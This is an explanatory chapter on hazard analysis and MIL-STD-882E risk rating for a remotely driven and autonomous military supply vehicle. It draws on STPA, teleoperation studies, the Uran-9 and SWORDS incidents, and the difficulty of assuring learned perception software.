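Engineers usually begin with a *preliminary hazard list*, which they can write before there is a detailed design. People who know the vehicle, the route and similar machines write down whatever might hurt somebody. For the supply vehicle, they would list the moving two-tonne vehicle itself, its load of ammunition, the house 200 metres from the track, and soldiers who may be lying down in the dark. The list takes an afternoon to write, but it includes only the hazards those people think of.

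In *functional hazard analysis*, engineers go through the vehicle's functions instead, asking what happens if the vehicle fails to perform each one, performs it at the wrong moment or performs it badly. For example, a vehicle that loses its link in step 1 must stop, so the hazard is that it keeps rolling with nobody driving. In step 3 it must carry on, so the hazard is that it halts in the open because somebody left the old response in the software. The engineers also note how bad each outcome could be, for use in the risk ratings.

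This method assumes that the listed functions are the right ones. But a vehicle can hurt somebody even when each part does what its designers specified, if the combination is dangerous.

### Losses, hazards and who controls what

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control over the whole system, whether or not a part has failed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four stages: naming the losses to prevent, mapping who controls what, listing the commands that could be dangerous, and working out why someone or something would give them.

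The unit names three losses: a person dies or is injured (L1), the vehicle is lost or damaged (L2), and the supplies do not arrive (L3). It then lists the hazards that could lead to them.

- H1: the vehicle is moving too close to a person (L1).
- H2: the vehicle is off the cleared track (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: the vehicle is standing still in view of the enemy (L2, L3).

STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than most safety work. It means a state of the whole vehicle that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings, so mud on the camera counts as a cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning components in them, because an early focus on components makes it easy to overlook other causes of the same state. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the vehicle must not move close to a person".

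The second stage maps the control loops. In remote driving, the soldier sends commands by radio and gets video back, which updates the soldier's mental picture of where the vehicle is and what lies ahead. In unsupervised driving, software takes over that role, using information from cameras and track sensors. The soldier, now one level above the software, chooses the route and departure time but receives reports only when there is a link. Even this simple map exposes a weakness, because the soldier still has the authority to call off a night run but may have no information that would prompt the decision.

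### The command "stop", with two different drivers

A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed; gives it when it causes a hazard; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or ends it too soon or holds it too long. Each entry in the analysis has to include the context, because whether "stop" is safe depends on it. On the supply run, stopping prevents H1 but can cause H3.

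| Kind of unsafe command | "Stop" on the supply run | Why a remote driver might do this | Why the software might do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No stop with a person on the track ahead (H1) | The video froze on an empty track | The detector took a person lying down for a rut |
| Given when dangerous | A stop in view of an enemy drone, with the track clear (H3) | A shadow looked like a wire | Tall grass counted as an obstacle |
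| Wrong time or order | A stop too late to halt short of a person (H1) | The picture was half a second old | The detector needed several images to register the person |
| Wrong duration | The brake released with a person still in front (H1) | The person had left the picture, but not the track | The person crouched and the detector lost them |

The unsafe commands are the same whether a soldier or software drives the vehicle, but their causes are almost entirely different. Engineers who copy the step 1 analysis and replace "soldier" with "software" will therefore get the causes wrong.

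The last stage of STPA turns each cause into a full scenario. Leveson and Thomas give an aircraft example in which wheel speed briefly reads zero while the brakes are controlling a skid, so the automatic braking system registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. The supply vehicle could fail similarly on wet clay. The brakes lock the tracks, the track sensors read zero, and the software registers a standstill. It then ends the stop command and prepares to steer round the person while the vehicle is still sliding towards them. A remote driver would see the picture moving and keep braking. The engineers therefore require the software to confirm a standstill from a second source, such as a motion sensor, before it releases the brake.

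Other scenarios begin with a correct command that the vehicle does not carry out. In remote driving, jamming may block the soldier's "stop". A broken brake has the same effect in both remote and autonomous driving. The engineers keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. For example, they still have to account for a detector that misses people, even though the bumper cuts the motors on contact.

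The unit repeats the exercise for its other commands and compares remote driving with the unsupervised night runs.

| Source of danger | From remote to unsupervised driving | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or jamming of the soldier's commands | Vanishes | No soldier is steering |
| Tired or overloaded driver | Vanishes | Fatigue can still affect whoever plans the route |
| Brake failure, or tracks sliding on mud | Remains | No driver is there to notice the slide |
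| Halting in view of the enemy | Remains | Software may halt more often, for harmless objects |
| Blind spots | Remains | They depend on the sensors fitted |
| Misperception by software | New | Nobody checks the detector's output |
| Conditions absent from the training data | New | A soldier could often improvise |
| A correct rule applied in the wrong situation | New | A soldier could break the rule |
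| Deception of the software's sensors | New | A soldier may be fooled too, but by different means |
| An injury that nobody notices | New | The vehicle may drive on |

The hazards that disappear are absent only for the first 11 km. They all return in the last kilometre, which a soldier still drives remotely. Supervised driving, which the table leaves out, has its own hazards because a person and software share the job.

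### Delay, narrow view and overload

Experiments give some idea of how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route while the researchers delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. At 15 km/h, the supply vehicle travels 1.25 metres in 300 milliseconds.

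Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because their drivers did not slow down significantly more at longer delays. This is a weak basis for a limit because, with only ten drivers, the data are also compatible with a further slowdown as large as the one between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Drivers who stop adapting to longer delays may also have run out of ways to compensate.

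Delays in real vehicles can be longer. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that a remotely driven car could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, and concludes that the car was safe to operate below 20 km/h. The supply vehicle's top speed is lower, but at that speed it would still travel about 3 metres in 750 milliseconds. The paper's conclusion is also based on only about 250 seconds of recorded driving.

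A narrow field of view can hide people just before the vehicle reaches them. If the supply vehicle's only camera covers 90 degrees, a person standing 2 metres to the side of its path leaves the picture when the vehicle is still 2 metres short of them. At full speed the vehicle covers that distance in half a second, and the driver will not see the person step into its path during that time.

An operator can become overloaded when handling several vehicles at once. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020), people found three drones fairly manageable but had more trouble with more than six. Part of the reason is that the operator has to keep the drones from interfering with one another, and the number of pairs rises from three with three drones to 15 with six. Ground vehicles sharing one track would create the same kind of work, though the numbers from the drone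 experiment do not apply to them directly.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best-known failure of a remote link in combat is that of Russia's Uran-9, a robot the size of a small tank with a 30 mm cannon. In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, reported on its trials in Syria. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, the operators could control it at an average of only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once, and the robot had to stand still to shoot.

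Bendett (2018) notes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that the designers intended a range of 3 km, but buildings reduced it by up to nine-tenths. A public video of earlier testing shows a large field with few obstacles, where the problem would not have appeared. Anisimov also warned that operators at a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around such a robot and respond in time.

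These figures are fairly credible, because an official of the Russian ministry had little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon. But the English accounts are second-hand, and Bendett adds the caution "if true". It is also unclear what "loss of control" meant, as Task & Purpose pointed out. A robot that stands still for 90 minutes is a very different hazard from one that keeps moving. Nobody has published the number of missions, so the 19 incidents do not give a failure rate.

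Some press coverage got the details wrong. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives the range as 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, about a ninth of Anisimov's figure, which was for low-rise buildings. Business Insider gives the right distance but also reports high-rise buildings. An engineer who used either version to set a limit on a radio link would get it wrong. The unit measures its own link along the actual track, with the vehicle loaded and driving between the buildings there.

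### What happened to SWORDS

SWORDS was a small American tracked robot with a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The US Army shipped three to Iraq in 2007. The following April, Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had quickly withdrawn them after a gun, in the words of the programme's head, Kevin Fahey, "started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) turned this into a story of rebellion, in which the robots apparently tried to aim at American soldiers.

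SWORDS was not withdrawn. In *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), Fahey told Wired's Danger Room blog that it was still deployed. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. The third happened after testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. The motor overheated and shut itself off, and the robot slid back down.

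That account comes from a company defending its product, and it does not settle whether a gun ever moved. In the correction Danger Room printed, Fahey denied the withdrawal but did not take back the remark about the gun. However, there is good evidence that the Army restricted the robots. A Foster-Miller executive, who had no commercial reason to say so, told the trade magazine National Defense that Army leaders had safety concerns and kept the robots in fixed positions.

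The manufacturer's version is more useful to a hazard analyst than the legend. A loose wire can make a motor act as if it had received a command, a scenario that STPA requires the analyst to consider. The slide is a more serious problem for the supply vehicle, whose safe state includes switching off its motors. If a waiting point is on a slope, the vehicle could reach its safe state and then roll onto the person it stopped for. The engineers therefore add a brake that holds without power and choose level waiting points.

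### When a person only watches

Supervisors' minds wander when the task is monotonous, even without a phone to distract them, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). Keeping their eyes on the road does not prevent this.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers each supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lane to reveal an object the automation would not avoid, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. They apparently saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

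That result suggests a problem with the unit's step 2. The rule that the soldier must press the stop button without waiting for the software is sensible, but after 100 uneventful trips the soldier would come to trust the software to stop the vehicle. The unit should put dummies on the track at unpredictable times, so that the soldier regularly has to act.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a simulator experiment. Each of 48 drivers completed four drives, covering manual and automated driving by day and after dark. Every drive contained six events, such as a pedestrian walking out of a side alley. The drivers knew that the automation could not detect hazards. When driving manually, most of them reacted before a possible danger became a real one, but with the automation on, they tended to wait until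 it had. They also took longer to notice hazards in the dark, when the supply vehicle will make half its supervised trips.

Late takeover is the best-measured of these hazards. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers need to take control after a car asks them to. In one analysis they cite, the studies' mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The average in reports from four vehicle manufacturers was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not match real driving. Most studies find that a minority of drivers take much longer than average.

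With the 2.72-second average instead of the two seconds assumed earlier, the supply vehicle would need 15.7 metres to stop from full speed and 4.3 metres from 5 km/h. A stop button is simpler than a steering wheel, which should help the soldier. But the drivers in those studies had a warning, which a soldier will not get if the vehicle fails to detect somebody. Liang and colleagues also found that drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms, so warning the soldier much earlier would not fully solve the problem.

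Confusion over who is in control can arise whenever two controllers share a vehicle. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla* (2023), an experimenter asked a driver to turn the autopilot back on, and the driver was surprised to learn that it was off. Similar confusion can occur where the supply vehicle begins its last kilometre, because the software may hand over control while the soldier still thinks the software is steering. The engineers therefore have the vehicle stop there and wait until the soldier takes control with a deliberate action. They apply the same rule whenever someone presses the stop button.

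### When nobody watches

An unsupervised vehicle depends on its perception software, most of which learns from examples. Engineers cannot write a complete rule for what a person looks like, so they train a neural network on many images. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that this leaves no complete specification to check the network against, and no way to get hard evidence that it will work in every situation. The network may miss a person, detect one where there is none, or put a real person in the wrong place, and each error leads to a different unsafe command.

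Machine-learning systems are more likely to make mistakes in conditions that their training data did not include. A detector trained on people walking upright in daylight may not recognise a soldier crawling at night under a thermal blanket. Combinations of conditions are especially easy to miss, since the training images may include rain, darkness and stretcher parties, but no stretcher party in the rain at night. A separate safeguard is needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Off-road driving adds to the difficulty because it is less structured, and Luber and Navas rate it as harder than driving on roads despite significant progress.

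Software can also perceive everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. The SWORDS motor shut down on the slope to protect itself, as it should have, but the shutdown let the robot slide. The supply vehicle might detect a wounded soldier on the track, stop at the proper distance and wait with its motors off, attracting drones to someone who cannot move away. Testing the detector would not reveal this fault, because the detector worked correctly. STPA can find it because the analyst has to ask when a correct stop would be dangerous.

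As with breaches of the operating limits, an enemy can cause any of these failures on purpose. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask, for every scenario, whether an adversary could block, falsify or intercept the information or the command. Broadly, this covers deceiving the sensors, interfering with positioning and tampering with the software.

### Can anyone list every hazard on a battlefield?

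A sceptic can reasonably object that looking for these hazards is hopeless, because the number of things that can go wrong is limited in a factory but not on a battlefield, with its weather, wreckage, frightened people and an enemy devising new tactics. Regulators see the same difficulty in much calmer settings. At a British workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, participants listed the completeness of the operating domain among the main challenges, and one group noted that human-operated systems often cope better with trespassers (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, 2025).

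STPA does not refute the objection. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe command provably complete, but this covers only the ways a command can go wrong, not the situations or the causes. One of their lists of causes ends with "Etc." Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps, but it cannot show that none are left.

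In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that unintended consequences are often predictable but missed because nobody looked for them. They applied a modified STPA to a simple program that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the drafting. The analysis produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, including some they would not otherwise have thought of, such as sending people out in dangerous conditions. The experiment shows that a systematic search finds more candidate hazards, but it does not show that the search finds the most important ones. Conventional STPA also takes a lot of expert time, which a unit at war may not have.

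Engineers do not need to foresee every cause of a hazard. Operating limits reduce the number of situations the vehicle may enter. If the unit has never analysed deep snow, for example, it can forbid the vehicle to drive in it. For the situations that remain, Schneider and colleagues propose moving part of the safety work to the time of use, when the system can resolve some of the unknowns that its developers could not. A run-time monitor, a separate and simpler system that can override the driving software, might check only whether something solid is within stopping distance. It would stop the vehicle for a crawling soldier, a fallen tree or an object nobody had imagined, because it responds to the hazard whatever its cause. This is a practical reason to keep the list of hazards short and general.

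The reply works only if the vehicle can detect that it has left its limits or that a hazard is present. A monitor that uses the same muddy camera as the driving software will miss the same person. Even a good monitor does not protect against a hazard missing from the list, and the stops it triggers may expose the vehicle to the enemy. The engineers should therefore record which conditions they examined, which they excluded and how the vehicle would detect a change, and add to the list after every unexplained stop.

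## Rating the risk when software takes control

The engineers rate each hazard by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, to decide which hazards the unit should deal with first and how much testing the driving software needs. This works reasonably well for brakes and cables. But nobody can look up how often new software will fail, so the US military rates software by a different method.

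### Which harms count

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so their designers can't treat all harm as unwelcome, as civilian safety engineers can. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harm connected with a defence system into three categories, using the example of a missile battery that protects a city from air attack.

- *Unintended harm by the system.* Debris from an interception falls on a house, or a missile launches without a command.
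- *Intended harm to a threat.* The missile destroys the attacking aircraft.
- *Harm from the threat itself.* The aircraft gets through and bombs the city.

Only unintended harm is a safety risk in the usual sense. Safety engineers try to make risk as low as they can, and doing that with intended harm would defeat the purpose of a weapon. Commanders and the law of armed conflict govern intended harm. The enemy causes harm from the threat, though the battery can reduce it or, by attracting attacks, add to it. This harm is extremely hard to calculate, but Braun and colleagues still want decision-makers to weigh it, since without a threat there would be little reason to accept the dangers of the battery.

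Unintended harm can occur without a malfunction. Falling debris can hurt people even when an interception goes perfectly. If an armed robot mistakes a farmer for a soldier and shoots him, that harm is also unintended, even if the gun worked properly, because the farmer posed no threat.

The supply vehicle is unarmed, so there is no intended harm to exclude from the rating. Its unintended harm includes running over a soldier or a villager. The threat is drones, which would attack soldiers carrying the same supplies on foot. A commander might argue that the night runs save more lives than they endanger, and might well be right. That argument matters when an official decides whether to accept the risk, but the engineers keep it out of the rating because it does not make the vehicle less likely to hit someone.

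It also matters who benefits. Braun and colleagues borrow the term "risk subsidy" for a system whose good overall record hides unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. They argue that their balance avoids this by comparing benefit and collateral damage within a single scenario. This argument is fairly convincing for a missile battery, which protects many of the people its debris could fall on. It is weaker for the supply track, where soldiers get most of the benefit and a villager may bear part of the risk.

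### The current edition of the US standard

The American method comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard on 27 September 2023. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) gives the new definition, which covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property from military operations and, where practicable, wider effects on the services that civilian life depends on. If the supply vehicle crushed the village's water pipe, the engineers would therefore have to consider the damage to the pipe and, where practicable, the village's loss of water.

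Change 1 does not seem to have altered the rating tables. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists changes to wording, references and layout. The values below come from the 2012 text.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a revision F of the standard. A working group set up in 2021 could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting one from outside government. The group identified 31 outside candidates, thought only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. By October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The Air Force was to prepare revision F only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved.

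More recent documents still cite the old edition. The Department of the Air Force (2026) refers to MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current version. Anyone who finds "882F" in a contract should ask which draft the writer meant.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

The Department of Defense uses four severity categories. Each also has a criterion for environmental damage, which the table leaves out.

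| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

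The severity categories are broad. Marginal covers both a sprained wrist that keeps a soldier off work for one day and an injury that needs two months in hospital but heals fully. The hazard "vehicle strikes a person" is rated Catastrophic whether a human or software is driving, because a two-tonne tracked vehicle can kill somebody even at 5 km/h.

The engineers then estimate the probability and read the risk level from a matrix.

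| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
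| Improbable | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings, such as a sign telling soldiers to keep off the track, can never move a hazard to that level. The risk level also determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

The numerical ranges are guidance from an appendix. A programme may define its own but must record them. Without usable numbers, it uses descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", which two competent engineers could easily apply differently.

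### One in a thousand what?

The appendix allows the engineers to express probability per vehicle lifetime, mile, year or almost any other unit of exposure. The same danger can therefore get a different rating depending on the unit they choose.

The supply vehicle's engineers estimated one serious injury in 10,000 trips without safeguards and one in 100,000 with them. When risk is counted per trip, both figures fall in the Remote category, so the hazard is rated Serious with or without the safeguards, despite the tenfold reduction.

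Suppose they count per vehicle lifetime instead, and a vehicle lasts 500 trips. Even with the safeguards, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of seriously injuring someone during its life, which is Occasional and raises the rating to High. But if drones usually destroy these vehicles after 50 trips, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and the rating drops back to Serious. The rating improves because the enemy destroys the vehicle sooner, although a person on the track is in as much danger as before. Armies that buy cheap, expendable robots should be especially careful about measuring risk per vehicle lifetime.

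The unit decides to count a year of trips along the track, regardless of which vehicles make them. With 300 trips, the chance of a serious injury over the year is about 3 in 1,000. The hazard is therefore Occasional and the risk High. The engineers also record the estimate per trip, so that a reader can recalculate the rating if the number of trips changes.

### How the matrix can put risks in the wrong order

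Coarse matrices can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose that, over the same period, one fault has a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss, and another has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss. The average loss is $20 for the first and $8,100 for the second. Both probabilities are Remote, but the first loss is Catastrophic and the second only Critical, so the matrix rates the $20 risk Serious and the $8,100 risk Medium.

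The main cause is the width of the Remote row, which covers a thousandfold range of probability. Something similar can happen with injuries. A fatal accident with a probability of 2 in a million outranks the loss of a foot with a probability of 9 in 10,000, although the second is 450 times as likely. Some people may think a death is more than 450 times as bad as losing a foot, but a programme that uses the matrix assumes this without anybody noticing, when it should have to argue for it.

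The matrix's highest severity category, Catastrophic, does not distinguish between running over one soldier and setting off a load of ammunition beside a full dugout.

The rating also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. The annual risk of hitting a person was 3 in 1,000, or High. Splitting it into ten equally likely causes, such as mud on the lens, a person lying down and a late brake command, would give each a probability of 3 in 10,000 and a rating of only Serious, although the vehicle would be no safer. This is another reason to keep the list of hazards short and to rate the whole danger of hitting a person before looking at its causes.

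The matrix is still useful because it is quick, different programmes can use the same one, and somebody has to state how likely a death is. The standard permits a different matrix if the service formally approves it. A simpler precaution is to keep the estimated numbers beside the ratings and use the numbers to decide which of two hazards to fix first.

### Why software needs a separate method

A manufacturer can run a hundred brake cables until they snap and estimate how long the next one will last. Software does not wear out, but it may work correctly for months and then fail every time a particular set of conditions comes up. The Department of Defense describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" and rules out basing the estimate on historical data.

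One cautious response is to assume that the software always fails. Engineers often combine failure probabilities in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the events that together lead to a mishap. According to the joint services' software handbook, quoted in a conference talk published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association, engineers should set the probability of a software error to 1 when no analysis supports a lower figure.

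For example, suppose a person is in the vehicle's path on one trip in 50, and a separate obstacle sensor fails to stop the vehicle one time in 1,000. If the engineers assume that the learned detector misses everyone, they estimate one collision in 50,000 trips. If they assume that it misses one person in 100, they estimate one in 5 million. An unsupported miss rate could therefore make the estimated risk a hundred times lower. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but mud could cover both at once.

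Under the standard's usual method, how much analysis and testing the software must receive depends on how much control it has and how bad the result could be. The method does not use a probability of software failure.

### The five software control categories

A *software control category* is a rating of how much control a piece of software has over a hazard. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls the use of these categories a unique feature of MIL-STD-882E. Category 1 means the most control, and higher numbers mean less.

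| Category | What the software does | Example on a supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene to prevent the mishap | Steering at night with no supervisor or separate monitor |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Steering while a soldier holds a stop button |
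| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant safeguards for each hazardous condition | Proposing a move that a soldier must confirm, with independent checks |
| 4. Influential | Provides information for decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | Shading soft ground on a map |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | Counting delivered crates |

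Categories apply to individual functions, so one vehicle will usually have software in several categories. The first two categories differ in whether an effective intervention is possible in time. The same test separates supervised autonomy from high autonomy, except that here the safeguard can be a machine.

### From criticality to the level of rigour

The engineers combine the control category with the severity to get a *software criticality index*.

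| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigour*, which is how much analysis and testing the software must receive. It also determines the risk the programme must record if it skips any of that work.

| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is missing or incomplete |
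|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that there is no safety impact | None |

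An index of 1 means that an error could be very serious and that the developers have a lot of work to do. It does not mean that the software is dangerous, even though this table looks like the risk matrix. The programme manager may decline to pay for the work, but must then seek formal acceptance of the risk shown in the last column. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (JS-SSA, 2018), from the armed services' joint software safety authorities, gives more guidance on doing the work.

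### The supply vehicle's software at each step

The engineers can now rate the driving software for the hazard "vehicle strikes a person". In step 1, the software only draws boxes around possible people on the remote driver's screen, and the driver still has to watch the whole picture.

| Step | Role of the driving software | Severity | Control category | Index | Risk if required work is missing |
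|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote driving | Marks possible people for the driver | Catastrophic | 4 | 3 | Medium |
| 2. Supervised waypoint driving | Steers while a soldier watches | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | High |
| 3. Unsupervised night runs | Steers with nobody watching | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | High |

Between steps 1 and 2, the developers have to add analysis of the design and the code because the software now has enough control to cause an injury, even though the possible injury is no worse than before.

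The rating for step 1 depends on how the driver uses the boxes. After a few weeks, a tired soldier may stop scanning the picture and brake only when a box appears. A missing box could then lead directly to a death. The unchanged software would now belong in category 2 and need the highest level of rigour.

In step 2 the category depends on speed. At 5 km/h the soldier can usually stop the vehicle within a few metres, so can reasonably count as a safeguard. At full speed the soldier cannot stop it in time to avoid a villager who appears 10 metres ahead, so the software is in category 1.

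The step 2 software does not belong in category 3, even though a human is "in the loop". Category 3 software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, whereas this vehicle keeps moving unless somebody intervenes. A contractor might still prefer category 3 because it would lower the index to 2 and save the cost of analysing the code.

The move from step 2 to step 3 raises the control category but leaves the required work unchanged. When a death is possible, categories 1 and 2 both have an index of 1, the top of the scale, so removing the last human does not change the index. One could argue that the software is already getting the fullest treatment available, but a manager who looks only at the index would conclude that unsupervised driving needs no more evidence than supervised driving.

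Another table in the Department of Defense standard does distinguish the two steps. It is optional guidance for rating a known software defect. A defect that can lead directly to a death rates High. If one independent interlock or human action could still prevent the death, the defect rates Serious. With two such safeguards it rates Medium, and with three it rates Low. Suppose tests show that the detector misses people who are crawling. In step 2 the soldier's stop button is one remaining safeguard, so the defect rates Serious. In step 3, without another safeguard, it rates High.

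This count of safeguards is crude because it gives a bored supervisor the same weight as a mechanical cut-out. But it shows how many safeguards the unit loses by sending the soldier away, and the engineers use it alongside the index.

A remotely driven vehicle can also have software in the top category. The software that stops the vehicle when the link drops is in category 1 from the first day, unless a separate device also cuts the motors. The software that displays the live video is in category 2, because the driver has to act at once on what it shows. Careful software work is therefore needed before the vehicle begins to steer itself.

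### A failure rate needs a stated environment

The method does not require an estimate of the software failure rate, but someone eventually has to estimate how often the vehicle will hit people. A single miss rate for a learned detector means little without a description of where that rate applies.

Suppose a detector misses one standing person in 1,000 but half of the people lying down. On a training range where 1 per cent of the people it meets are lying down, it misses about 6 people in 1,000. Near the front, where soldiers take cover, perhaps 20 per cent are lying down. The same detector, with the same internal settings, would then miss about 100 people in 1,000, roughly 17 times as many.

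An engineer can honestly use either figure for the place it describes, but using the training-range figure at the front would badly mislead people. The rating therefore has to refer to the written operating limits, and engineers have to recalculate it if the unit changes the route or the season changes the ground cover. Even then, they may not know the true mix of people and postures. Determining how many trials it takes to establish a low miss rate is a separate testing problem.

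Retraining raises a similar problem. The standard ties the risk of a test or deployment to a specified configuration of hardware and software, so a detector retrained on 5,000 new images is a new configuration. It may find people better in snow but worse in long grass, so the old rating does not carry over automatically.

### What code inspection finds in a neural network

An index of 1 differs formally from an index of 2 only in requiring the developers to analyse the code as well. This is valuable in ordinary software, because a reviewer can find the line that releases the brake when the track sensors read zero and see that it will cause trouble on wet clay.

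A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, often millions of them. The code around those numbers mainly multiplies and adds, so a reviewer can read every line without learning whether the network will recognise a soldier under a thermal blanket. The standard's definition of software covers these numbers because it includes data as well as instructions, but reading them would not help much either.

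Code analysis is of some use here because it can reveal ordinary mistakes that can kill people, such as scaling images wrongly, using a picture that is half a second old or ignoring a warning from the camera. The danger is that a contractor will inspect this surrounding code thoroughly, report the code analysis as complete, and leave the official thinking that somebody has examined how the vehicle recognises people.

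Requirements analysis, which comes earlier, also has a weakness. "Detect every person within 13 metres" is a good requirement for the vehicle, but nobody can expand it into a complete specification for a learned detector. In-depth testing is the part of the required work that still applies best, and engineers have to rely on it much more than they would for ordinary software.

### Adapting the method to learned software

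One possible improvement is to borrow from the car industry. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and explains how to use ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, in a military setting. This should help with electronics and conventional software. But ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, and a detector that misses a crawling soldier may be working as designed. A companion car standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of shortfall. Both were written for vehicles on public roads, where people don't usually try to blind the cameras as an enemy might.

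The Pentagon could also change its own tables. DeLuca and Vega show that its AI office has a place in the working group on MIL-STD-882E, but they do not say how many of the 62 gaps concern learned software. In the meantime, a programme can get approval for a tailored version of the software tables. Under the standard's guidance, the tailored version should meet or exceed the original level of rigour, so a programme may add work on the training data but should not drop the code analysis to make room for it.

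The supply vehicle's engineers add three tasks for the detector. They compare the training images with the operating limits and list every permitted condition that has few or no examples. They report the miss rate separately for people standing, crouching, crawling and lying down, by day and at night, rather than as a single average. After each retraining they repeat the tests for all these conditions, including those the new images were not meant to affect.

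These tasks would give an official much better information than code analysis alone. However, there is no agreed amount of work on data that completes the analysis of a neural network. Two careful teams could study the same detector, and one could call the required work complete while the other recorded a High risk.

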